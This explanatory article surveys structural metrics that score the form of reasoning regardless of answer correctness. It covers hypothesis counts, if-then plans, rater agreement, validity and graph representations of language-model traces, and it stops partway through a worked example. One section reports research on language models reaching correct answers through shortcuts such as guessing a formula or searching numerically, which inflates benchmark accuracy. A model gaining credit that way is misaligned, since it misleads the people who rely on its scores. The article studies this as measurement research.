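# Structural metrics of reasoning quality that ignore answer correctness

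## What it means to score the form of reasoning

A structural metric measures the form of a piece of reasoning, regardless of whether the final answer is right. Examples include the number of explanations a doctor lists for a patient's symptoms, the number of links a student draws on a concept map, and the share of a text that goes back over earlier steps. Teachers and psychologists scored people in this way long before language models existed. Researchers now apply similar metrics to reasoning traces, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. They mainly study traces from reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering.

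A structural score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so people can use it on problems where nobody knows the answer. For the same reason, a high score does not necessarily mean the reasoning is good, and researchers have to test whether it does for each metric.

### Answers, steps and faithfulness

Structural scoring is easy to confuse with answer checks, step checks and rubric grading. An answer check measures accuracy by comparing the final answer with a key. A step check tests whether each statement is true and follows from what came before. In mathematics, a program can do part of this work by redoing the arithmetic or verifying a formal proof. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) recommends such mechanical checks wherever the subject allows them. It treats rubric grading, in which a rater gives points using a written list of criteria, as a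 weaker fallback. A structural metric that counts branches gives the same score to an argument with five sound branches and an argument with a false statement in each of its five branches, but a step check distinguishes them.

Tests of faithfulness check whether a trace reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, usually by corrupting the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced one word of a trace with its antonym and measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell. On questions that mostly require knowledge, the replacement changed 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language in which the models had less knowledge to draw on. So two traces with the same form can affect the answer to very different degrees, and counting branches or hedges would not reveal the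 difference.

### Why anyone wants such a score

The simplest reason to score the form of reasoning is that there may be no answer key. Nobody can check a forecast about an election two years away until the election happens, and some patients leave hospital without a certain diagnosis. Scoring form also helps learners. A student told only that a diagnosis is wrong does not know what to do differently next time, whereas a teacher can work with the observation that the student considered only one explanation. Nwadike and colleagues similarly complain that accuracy gives developers little help in finding where a language model's solution went wrong.

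A reasoner can also reach the right answer by luck, using a method that would fail on the next question, and still get full marks from an answer check. Ren, Zhai and colleagues measured how often language models do this on science questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026). They looked for solutions that replace the step the question is meant to test with guessing, numerical search or a remembered formula. In one case, a model had to find a general formula for a sequence. It listed the first few terms, identified a resemblance to a known family of sequences, tried the golden ratio and found that it fit. It did not show that the formula holds for the terms it had not checked.

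To measure such shortcuts at scale, the researchers had experts with doctorates label 300 solutions, then used part of those labels to tune a panel of three judge models (language models that label another reasoner's text). The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by specialists. Among answers that an ordinary benchmark would mark correct, the flagged share was highest for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models (44.1%), and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (8.2%). These figures are probably too low, since the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

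A further experiment supports the view that shortcuts inflate accuracy. Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a question. Under the strictest wording, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so correct answers reached through shortcuts accounted for more than half of the drop in accuracy.

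Whether a solution takes a shortcut is partly a matter of judgement, though. One of the rejected solutions finds six consecutive primes with a given product by estimating their size and testing nearby numbers. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer is correct, and a reader who cares only about proof might well accept it. The solution fails only if one believes the question was meant to test number theory rather than search.

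Step checking was a poor substitute for that judgement. When Ren and colleagues ran a step checker over 226 correct solutions, it passed 14.7% of those that took shortcuts and flagged 53.0% of those that didn't for local slips.

### Two write-ups of one case

In an invented case, a 60-year-old smoker comes to an emergency department with sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to the back. Blood pressure is 30 points lower in the left arm than in the right. The patient has an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Two junior doctors each write a note before anyone knows the diagnosis.

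The longer note reads: "Probably a heart attack, because the pain came on suddenly and the patient smokes. It could also be a clot in the lung, pericarditis or perhaps acid reflux. If the troponin is raised, treat for a heart attack. If it is normal and oxygen is low, scan for a clot." (Pericarditis is inflammation of the sac around the heart, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.)

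The shorter note reads: "Aortic dissection, because the blood pressure differs between the arms. Scan the aorta now."

| What the scorer counts | Longer note (wrong) | Shorter note (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 4 | 1 |
| If-then statements | 2 | 0 |
| Hedges ("probably", "could", "perhaps") | 3 | 0 |
| Findings tied to a diagnosis by "because" | 2 | 1 |

The longer note has the higher count on every line, but acting on it could kill the patient, because the blood-thinning drugs that doctors give for a heart attack are dangerous in a dissection. The note is still useful as evidence, because a teacher who reads it can see that the writer went wrong by never using the tearing pain or the unequal pressures. The shorter note could come from an expert who recognised the pattern at once, or from a student who had read about dissection that morning. A doctor who habitually considers four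 explanations may still be right more often over a hundred patients, but one case is not enough to tell.

The table also doesn't show that someone has to decide whether a hedge adds or subtracts a point. In this example, the writer was right to express doubt about a heart attack but directed that doubt at the wrong alternatives.

### How much of the answer gets into the score

Three kinds of structural metrics differ in how independent they are of correctness: pure counts, scores that require each element to be valid, and scores from a rater who has seen the answer.

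Pure counts require no knowledge of the subject, so a program with no medical information could fill in most of the table above using a word list and a few grammar rules. The Failed-Step Fraction in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) is also close to a pure count, because a step counts as "failed" if the model abandoned it, whether or not the step was true.

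Element-checked scores credit a hypothesis only if it fits the patient, or a link only if it is true. Many rubrics for clinical notes have this form. A clinician scoring the longer note this way might strike out acid reflux but still credit three hypotheses, so the wrong note would still score higher. In other settings, the checks bring the score very close to measuring correctness. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) applies structural scores to mathematical traces in several languages without using the final answer. A measure called anchor coverage averaged 0.91 for traces that ended correctly and 0.36 for those that did not, while a measure of harmful actions averaged 0.04 and 0.32, respectively. But a rater who can tell which steps are harmful already knows most of what is needed to find the answer.

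That dependence on the rater's ability is a practical problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model which cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, since judging the reasoning means verifying many steps. The shortcut study supports this. Without the reference answer, its panel found 76% of the expert-confirmed shortcuts in mathematics but only 44% in chemistry, where the judge models were near the limit of their competence.

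The obvious remedy is to hand the rater the answer, which produces an answer-informed score. The Filtered Reasoning Score of Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, is built in this way. A model writes 16 traces for each problem. For every trace the researchers average the probabilities of its least probable tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the lowest tenth, and take the result as the model's confidence. They pool the traces for a benchmark and keep the most confident tenth. A judge model then receives the question, the trace and the correct answer, and gives a sample of those traces marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. "Faithfulness" in this rubric means internal consistency and has nothing to do with the tests that damage a trace. With s as the mark on each dimension, the score for one trace is

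reasoning score = average over the four dimensions of (s − 1) / 4

so that a trace with four marks of 4 gets 0.75. The Filtered Reasoning Score is the mean of these values over the confident traces that the judge marked, usually multiplied by 100.

Two correct traces from the same small model show what the rubric measures. In one, the model works out the side of an octagon in three clean steps and gets 5 on every dimension. In the other, it has to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first finds a factor of 4, writes that this may be wrong, factorises both numbers, gets 12, writes that it is confused, repeats the calculation and ends with the correct answer, 23. The judge gave this trace 2 on every dimension, though one could also read it as a success, since the model caught its own mistake.

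The four marks are less independent than their names suggest. Across 54 model-benchmark pairs, faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with those three at only 0.35 to 0.61. Pathak and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the tasks, because an error in an arithmetic problem that harms one of these qualities usually harms the others. Another possible explanation is that a judge that has the answer forms one overall verdict and repeats it for all three marks. Their study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the judge always had the answer. The ten people whose marks were used to check the judge also had the answer, and their marks were within one point of the judge's 78% of the time.

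Still, the score measures more than accuracy. Among each model's most confident traces, Phi-4-Reasoning was right slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (79.3% vs. 77.1%) but scored lower (69.7 vs. 88.5). Many of its traces reached the solution and then became repetitive.

Others, including Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, also give the judge the answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a cleaner design that holds correctness fixed. The judge compares two traces that both reached the right answer, and its instructions include that fact, so correctness cannot affect which one it prefers.

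### Agreement between raters

Any score that depends on judgement raises the question of whether a second rater would give the same one. Raw agreement is a misleading guide. If two raters each call 90% of notes adequate and pick them at random, they will agree on 82% of notes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Measuring agreement among several raters* sets out, the formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

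where Po is the agreement observed and Pe the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The shortcut study shows how much correcting for chance can matter. An early version of its judge agreed with the experts on 81.2% of mathematics solutions, a kappa of 0.62. In chemistry it agreed on 63.6%, but chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was only 0.16. On the usual scale, 0.62 is "substantial" and 0.16 is "slight", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons read shoulder X-rays and scans, acknowledges that these bands are arbitrary.

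Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the shortcut study, two of the judge models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.81, but the early judge, which used one of those two models, agreed with the experts at only 0.42 across all subjects. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Whether the score measures what people want it to measure

Researchers who study tests call this validity. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for medical educators, describes validity as a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine but never prove. Two kinds of evidence matter most for structural metrics.

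Criterion validity is agreement between the score and an independent measure of the ability in question. For a count of hypotheses, that measure might be the doctor's diagnostic accuracy over many cases or a supervisor's rating of the doctor. Comparing experts with novices gives weaker evidence, because experts differ from novices in many ways unrelated to reasoning well. For example, experts may write shorter notes.

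Response-process validity concerns how people earn their points. *Developing a validity testing plan for a patient-reported outcome measure* describes the evidence as covering what people "do, think, or feel" when they respond. Researchers can collect it by asking people to think aloud during a test. A medical student who has learned to write down five diagnoses for every patient, whatever the symptoms, will have a high count of hypotheses without having done the thinking that the count is meant to reflect. The count can still keep its criterion validity for a while if the students who learn the trick are also the diligent ones. Answer checks have the same weakness, since a model can earn a mark by guessing a formula, which is not the process the examiner wanted to measure.

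Evidence of either kind holds only for the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but many doctors no longer recommend it for screening because false alarms lead to needless biopsies. It remains useful for following patients after treatment. Similarly, a count of hypotheses might help a tutor choose what to discuss with a student but be unfit for deciding who passes. In AI, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles discussed the validity of their measure.

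### Why a correlation can reverse within a question

Many validation studies correlate a structural score with accuracy over a large pool of questions. Hard questions confound this correlation because they produce both more wrong answers and longer traces with more backtracking (returning to an earlier point after leaving a line of reasoning). Backtracking then looks harmful even if it helps. The invented figures below describe 200 traces, 100 for each of two questions.

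| | Little backtracking | Much backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 64 of 80 right (80%) | 18 of 20 right (90%) |
| Hard question | 4 of 20 right (20%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) |
| Both questions together | 68 of 100 right (68%) | 42 of 100 right (42%) |

Within each question, traces with a lot of backtracking are correct 10 percentage points more often than the others. Across all the questions combined, they are correct 26 points less often, because most of them come from the hard question.

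Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the problem. Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models. They subtracted the question's average score from each trace's score, did the same with correctness, and correlated the differences. They dropped questions that a model always or never got right, since these can't show what separates success from failure.

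Reversals also occur in real data. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, analysed how long people spent on visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people who succeeded had spent longer than people who failed, with a slope of +0.24 on a logarithmic scale of time. Between puzzles the slope was −0.54, because people finish easy puzzles quickly and often solve them. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the overall difference in time between failures and successes was only a tenth of a standard deviation, which on its own would suggest that time hardly matters.

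Grouping by something other than questions can mislead in the same way. Resck and colleagues found that models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, but within any one language, less confident answers did not depend more on the reasoning. Comparing models carries the same risk, because a stronger model may differ from a weaker one in both style and accuracy without the style contributing to the accuracy.

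Sometimes the same trend appears across a whole dataset and within single problems. *Re²* (2026) reports on 128 responses to each problem, and longer responses were less accurate at both levels. Even this does not establish that length causes errors. The paper hypothesizes that a bad start leads the model to write more, and that it then seldom recovers.

The result also depends on how the comparison is made. Wang had only one attempt per model at each question, so comparing traces within a question meant comparing different models. On a test of relational reasoning, longer traces were associated with success when he fitted the models alone (+0.31) and with failure when he fitted them together with people on shared questions (−0.50).

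This problem is harder to avoid in studies of people, because a doctor cannot attempt the same case 16 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, as a language model can. These studies therefore compare different people on the same case, which controls for the difficulty of the case but not for differences in ability. The puzzle data that Wang used had no participant identifiers, so the longer times of successful solvers could mean either that persistence helps or that the better solvers were also more patient.

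## Counting hypotheses and if-then plans

Hypothesis breadth is the number of distinct explanations or answers that a reasoner considers. In medicine it usually means the length of the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Two careful scorers can get different counts from the same paragraph, even though this looks like the easiest structural metric to compute.

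### From a text to a number

A scorer marks every candidate explanation in the text, merges those that mean the same thing and counts what is left. Suppose a note reads: "Most likely a heart attack or another acute coronary syndrome. Myocardial infarction would fit the history. A clot in the lung is unlikely." The scorer marks four explanations, then merges "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", the medical term for the same condition. The scorer must also decide whether acute coronary syndrome, a category that includes heart attacks, is a separate hypothesis, and whether to count the clot, which the writer thought unlikely. Depending on these decisions, the count is one, two or three.

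Merging equivalent hypotheses is difficult even when a program does it. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to list every hypothesis that fits a set of data. In one task, each hypothesis is a logical formula that links the traits of two parents to a trait of their offspring. The program merges only simple rearrangements, such as "x or y" and "y or x", so it counts "x" and "x and (x or y)" as two hypotheses although they are true in exactly the same situations. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for scoring explanations, measures variety by what the hypotheses predict for new inputs, and by that standard the second formula adds nothing to the first. Comparing predictions suits someone who has to act on the hypotheses, but a biologist might still want to keep two mechanisms separate when they predict the same results.

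### One list under opposing rules

The score for a list of hypotheses depends on what the scorer chooses to reward. *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who requests a CT scan and lists four possible diagnoses: bowel obstruction, urinary stones, an inflamed gallbladder and pancreatitis. The scan shows pancreatitis. A plain count gives the doctor four points. Liu and colleagues divide the number of confirmed diagnoses by the number listed, so the doctor gets 1/4, or 0.25. A third option, an inclusion rule, gives full marks if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list.

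| Rule | All four diagnoses | Pancreatitis only | Gallbladder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Inclusion | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision (confirmed ÷ listed) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

These rules encourage different behaviour. Suppose the doctor thinks exactly one of the four diagnoses is right and gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Under the inclusion rule, the expected score is 0.40 for listing only the most likely diagnosis, 0.70 for listing the top two and 1.00 for listing all four. Expected precision is the average probability of the listed diagnoses, so for the same three lists it falls from 0.40 to 0.35 to 0.25. A doctor who wanted a high precision score would always list only one diagnosis, however uncertain the case.

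An inclusion rule can raise a language model's score. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro* reports results for three models from 2024 on 324 radiology quiz cases. GPT-4o's first diagnosis was right in 41.0% of cases, and one of its top three was right in 49.4%. Counting the top three raised the other two models' scores by seven to eight percentage points.

A scorer can also reward variety by counting the disease categories the list covers, or reward safety by checking whether the list includes conditions that no doctor should miss. For severe abdominal pain, these might include a ruptured aorta, a perforated bowel and bowel obstruction. The four-diagnosis list covers one of the three. Someone with medical knowledge has to write the safety list in advance, but the scorer doesn't need to know the patient's diagnosis. Precision and inclusion do require the confirmed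 diagnosis, so they partly check the answer.

Liu and colleagues used their precision rule to test whether well-written scan requests come from doctors who reason well. They graded 1,291 emergency CT requests from a Shanghai hospital for completeness, from A (a working diagnosis, clinical information and a question for the radiologist) down to X (none of these). Grade A requests had higher precision than grades C, D or X, but not significantly higher than grade B. Part of this result follows from the scoring, because a form without a diagnosis gets zero for precision. That cannot explain much of the gap between A and C, since 97.0% of all forms gave a diagnosis. A bigger concern is that the same radiologist graded the forms and scored the reasoning, and so may have scored the more complete forms more generously.

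### Experts do not list more

If the number of hypotheses measured skill, experienced doctors should list more of them than students. In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University looked at this by observing doctors and students with standardised patients, people trained to present a particular case. The Michigan State participants thought aloud, while those at McMaster watched a video of the encounter afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. The Michigan State work led to the well-known book *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, 1978).

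*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that people at every level of expertise worked in much the same way. They formed several hypotheses within a few minutes, then gathered information to confirm or exclude them. Experts generated "not more, not quicker, but better hypotheses", and the accuracy of those early hypotheses strongly predicted the final conclusion. Success on one case only weakly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers concluded that diagnostic skill depends mostly on knowledge of the disease in question, and many stopped looking for a general reasoning process.

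Later work found that students sometimes list more hypotheses than experts. *The characteristics of early diagnostic hypotheses generated by physicians (experts) and students* (Sisson, Donnelly and colleagues, 1991) compared specialists in internal medicine with third-year medical students. According to a review, *Expert/Novice differences in Diagnostic Medical Cognition* (Cuthbert, duBoulay and colleagues, 1999), the students generated more hypotheses on average in every scenario. The physicians' hypotheses were more general, and the two groups covered an equal share of the possible diagnostic categories.

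A plain count ignores how broad each hypothesis is. A physician who writes "some kind of kidney disease" gets one point, and a student who names three kidney diseases gets three, although the physician has left more possibilities open. Sisson and colleagues found that each participant generated a fairly consistent number of hypotheses across the three cases. Since diagnostic success varies much more from case to case, the number may reflect a personal habit more than an ability.

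In a study by Joseph and Patel (1990), which Cuthbert and colleagues also review, a growing list of hypotheses was a sign of missing knowledge. Joseph and Patel gave cases of hormone disorders to endocrinologists, who specialise in them, and to cardiologists. The endocrinologists produced their hypotheses early and fitted later findings into them without adding new ones. The cardiologists kept adding hypotheses even after they had most of the information they needed for the diagnosis, and they had trouble ruling out their earlier ones.

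Experts do not always consider fewer possibilities than novices, though. In a 1988 study by Lesgold and colleagues, trainee radiologists reading chest X-rays tended to stop at the most obvious explanation and miss less obvious ones. Whether more skilled people consider more hypotheses seems to depend on the task and on how inexperienced the novices are, so a hypothesis count validated in one specialty may mislead in another.

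### Premature closure

Doctors call it premature closure when someone settles on a diagnosis too early and stops considering alternatives. Preventing it is the main practical reason for wanting doctors to list several hypotheses. Sisson and colleagues' results suggest it could start with a very specific diagnosis based on little information, which rules out many others.

Early hypotheses are often right, which makes it hard to score reasoning by counting them. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined 119 visits to primary care doctors. In 78% of them, the doctor formed a correct hypothesis from the patient's main complaint alone, and in another 16% after hearing the rest of the history. Physical examination and urgent laboratory tests helped mainly by ruling out alternatives. A doctor with a short list of hypotheses after two minutes may therefore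 have settled on a diagnosis too soon or may have already found the right one.

A doctor who lists more hypotheses does not necessarily weigh them against each other, either. Arocha, Patel and Patel (1993), as summarised by Cuthbert and colleagues, studied medical students at three stages. The least experienced students considered one hypothesis at a time and tended to keep it even when findings contradicted it. Students at the middle stage considered several at once but were poor at eliminating them, and often used a different hypothesis for each finding. The most advanced students also considered several, but as competing explanations of the same findings, which allowed them to narrow the list. Counting hypotheses separates the beginners from the other two groups, but to separate the middle group from the advanced one, a scorer would have to record which findings each hypothesis explains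 and when the student drops it.

*Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* provides some evidence that kidney specialists and trainees diagnose more accurately when they combine their first impressions with an analysis of their initial hypotheses. No method of analysis was consistently better, and the effect of each varied with experience. The benefit came from examining hypotheses the doctors already had, so the study doesn't show that writing down more hypotheses would have helped.

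### Differential diagnosis by language models

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested how well 21 language models produce a differential diagnosis. They used 29 published cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and revealed each case in stages. The questions covered differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, treatment and a miscellaneous category. Models answered in free text, and a medical student matched each answer to the multiple-choice options in the manual's key. Full credit required every correct option and no incorrect ones.

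By this standard, models often failed more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. They did best on final diagnosis, and Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, says every model got that right more than 90% of the time. The press release also gives the 80% failure rate for all the models, whereas the paper says only that rates were often that high.

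The contrast is smaller in the paper's accuracy analysis, where differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis and only 8 points below choice of tests. The two sets of figures could be consistent if accuracy includes partial credit. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently. It gets all ten right only 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, of the time, so it fails 80% of such questions even though it judges most options correctly. A final diagnosis usually involves fewer correct options, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake.

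Rao and colleagues interpret the failures as models settling too early on single answers. That may be true, but the failure rate alone doesn't show it. A model that names only one diagnosis fails, but so does a model that lists every correct condition and adds one that the key excludes. The key decides which conditions count, so the test measures the content of the list.

The models also received the next batch of information even when their differential was wrong. A doctor with a poor differential might order the wrong tests and never see the result needed for the diagnosis. The study therefore cannot show how much harm a poor differential would do in practice. It tested models in 2025 with their optional reasoning settings off and included no doctors for comparison.

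To combine the five stages, Rao and colleagues introduced a score called PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy at each stage along one of five evenly spaced spokes, join the points to form a polygon, and divide its area by the area for a perfect model. The polygon consists of five triangles, and the area of each is proportional to the product of two neighbouring accuracies. With a₁ to a₅ as the accuracies in order around the chart, the score is therefore

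PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with 90% accuracy at every stage gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.81, and one with 80% gets 0.64. This squaring explains much of why PrIME-LLM spreads models out more than ordinary accuracy does. Overall accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90, and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98), so PrIME-LLM adds little information about which model is better.

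The formula does not always reward balanced ability, although Rao and colleagues want it to. A model with perfect accuracy at three neighbouring stages and 50% at the other two averages 80% and scores 0.65, slightly more than a model with 80% at every stage. If the two weak stages are not next to each other on the chart, the same accuracies give 0.60. The ranking can therefore depend on the order of the stages on the chart, which has nothing to do with medicine.

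### Benchmarks that score sets of hypotheses

A diagnostic key contains the conditions that its writers thought of. In an artificial problem, a program can instead list every hypothesis that fits the data, which makes it possible to measure how much of the full range a reasoner has found. Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace in this way. Besides the formulas about inherited traits, it has tasks in which a model proposes networks of causes to explain the results of experiments, or arrangements of blocks that would look the same from above. The model usually gets as many attempts as there are valid hypotheses, and a program computes three scores:

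- validity = proposals that fit the data / all proposals
- uniqueness = proposals that do not repeat an earlier one / all proposals
- recovery = distinct valid proposals / all valid hypotheses that exist

Suppose ten hypotheses fit the data. A model makes ten proposals. Nine of them fit, but they include only three distinct hypotheses. The tenth differs from those three and doesn't fit. Validity is 90%, uniqueness 40% and recovery 30%.

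A count of distinct hypotheses does not show whether they fit the data. In one small test on real data from yeast genetics, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 both had a uniqueness of 85.7%, but all of DeepSeek-R1's proposals fitted the experiments and none of Claude Opus 4's did. Checking validity alone can also mislead. On the hardest version of the inheritance task, GPT-4o had slightly higher validity than GPT-5 (68.1% vs. 65.1%) but recovered 14.1% of the possible hypotheses, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5.

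The strongest models found nearly all the valid hypotheses on the smaller causal and block problems, so Chen and colleagues gave three of them larger problems, with 160 and 125 valid hypotheses. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 kept a validity of 100%, but their recovery fell to between 58% and 79% because they repeated valid hypotheses they had already proposed. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well recover more.

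Repetition of this kind follows from a strong preference for a few answers. If a model draws N proposals independently from M valid hypotheses, and proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h), its expected recovery is

expected recovery = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

where the sum runs over all valid hypotheses. With ten equally likely hypotheses, ten draws recover 65% of them on average. If one hypothesis has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, ten draws recover only 19%, and even 100 draws recover only 67%. Validity is 100% throughout. The formula describes the benchmark only loosely, because the models could take their earlier proposals into account, but simply asking for more proposals did not help much there either. On the hardest inheritance task, Chen and colleagues tripled the number of attempts for three models. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude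 Opus 4 and fell for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Telling models to work through simple and then increasingly complex hypotheses had mixed results. Four of seven models recovered more hypotheses, and Grok 4 went from finding none of the complex ones to finding 17.2% of them. But DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery dropped from 25.6% to 6.4%, so such an instruction can evidently make a model miss hypotheses it would otherwise have found.

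Nobody can compute recovery for a real patient, because there is no complete list of the conditions that fit. *GEAR* does not need one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations by language models, describes it as a framework that scores a set of hypotheses on whether they fit the observations (consistency), whether they hold for further cases (generalizability) and how much they differ (diversity). One experiment started with 17,835 hypotheses generated by language models, all of which fitted the first observations of a puzzle. Testing them on up to four hidden observations eliminated many but not all. On one set of puzzles, the survivors made an average of about 1.5 different predictions per input. Grading against a single correct hypothesis would have marked some of those survivors wrong, although no observation had contradicted them.

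### If-then plans in patient handoffs

A list of hypotheses is more useful if it comes with a conditional plan, which states what to do or conclude if a given finding appears. Hospitals ask for such plans when one doctor hands patients over to another at the end of a shift, for example "If the fever returns, take blood cultures and call the surgeon." The widely used I-PASS scheme divides the handoff into five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning (which includes these conditional plans), and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

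An observer scores a handoff by checking whether each part is present. This basic check is structural because it does not depend on whether the fever returns or blood cultures would be the right response. "If anything changes, call me" could earn the same mark as a specific plan unless the observer also judges quality.

The best-known study of the scheme is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014), which covered 10,740 admissions in the children's units of nine hospitals. After the hospitals introduced I-PASS, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Doctors included more of the required elements in their handoffs and took no longer over each patient. The researchers compared the periods before and after the change instead of assigning hospitals at random, so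 other improvements could have contributed.

The study does not isolate the effect of the if-then element, because the hospitals introduced all five parts together, along with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the programme going. The drop in errors might have come from another part, such as receivers repeating the information back. A trial could test this by teaching some doctors the full scheme and others the same scheme without contingency plans, but no such trial appears to exist.

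### Branching phrases in model traces

Reasoning traces are too long to mark up by hand in large numbers, so some researchers count words instead. *PHRBENCH* (2026) does this in a study of how 18 language models handle false information. Its questions cover chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming, and most come with a false statement, such as that dry heat kills microbes by freezing their internal fluids. The benchmark records whether the model accepts, works around or corrects the false statement, and separately whether the final answer is right.

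Its measure of branching, called Branching Complexity, uses seven cues: "or", "either", "may", "possibly", "but", "on the other hand" and "case". The formula is

Branching Complexity = 100 × (number of cues in the response) / (number of words in the response)

The list is a poor way to find hypotheses and if-then plans. "In this case the patient may have a small but definite tear" has three cues in 12 words, a score of 25, but contains no alternatives. "If the pressures differ between the arms, scan the aorta; if they match, test the troponin" describes two branches but scores zero, because "if" is not on the list. "May" and "possibly" express doubt about a single idea as often as they introduce another. The count also does not distinguish alternatives the model explored from those it only mentioned.

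Differences in style between models outweigh any relation between branching score and accuracy. When the added information was true, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the 18 models, at 61.6%, and had the lowest branching score, 0.58. Qwen3-235B-A22B was nearly as accurate, at 58.2%, and had the highest branching score, 4.16. GPT-5.2's responses averaged only 43 tokens, which left little room for branching.

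In all seven Qwen models, responses that corrected the false statement and reached the right answer had more branching cues than the same model's other responses, but in the other eleven models they had fewer. Cues were usually most common when a model worked around the false statement without correcting it. These comparisons mix responses to different questions, so harder questions or more obvious falsehoods could account for some of the differences.

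The ratios between the scores for different behaviours are also oddly consistent within each model family. In all three GPT models, the branching scores for accepting the false statement and for correcting it are about 75% and 67% of the score for working around it. The Qwen models, from smallest to largest, share a different pair of ratios. Separate measurements on different models would rarely agree so closely, so these figures need confirmation from another dataset before anyone relies on them.

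## Turning a reasoning trace into a graph

Researchers turn a model's trace into a graph to see which alternatives the model followed up. Each point (a node) is a step of reasoning, and each arrow (an edge) leads from one step to another that uses it. A program can then measure the graph's shape.

### From text to arrows

Researchers split the trace into steps, label each step, draw arrows between steps and compute the measures. Most split the text at words that often start a new step, such as "wait", "therefore" or "alternatively". In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe CoT2Graph, a system that splits traces this way and joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the next one. They also tried methods that group sentences by meaning, but none gave stable boundaries.

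Labels record what a step does. *STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps into exploration, verification, backtracking, clarification and conclusion. Some other systems mark only the steps that the model abandoned.

Drawing the arrows takes the most judgement, and researchers usually leave it to a language model. In CoT2Graph, the model looks at every pair of steps and decides whether the later one depends on the earlier one, and how. One set of traces averaged 62 steps, and a trace of that length has 1,891 pairs. Feng and colleagues instead asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the whole graph in one response. In *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026), a model attaches each step to a single earlier step. This produces a tree, which is simpler but cannot show a step that combines two earlier results.

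Even the definition of a node varies between papers. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts for "Find the Time 1000 Days Later"?* (2025), each node is a distinct answer that the model proposes, so a trace with fifty steps and one answer contributes only one node.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. Its trace has eight steps, and the last column shows where the arrows into each step come from.

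| Step | Content | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem | – |
| 2 | Start a list: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 | 1 |
| 3 | The list reaches 30 with 14 numbers; this is too slow | 2 |
| 4 | There are 33 multiples of 3 | 1 |
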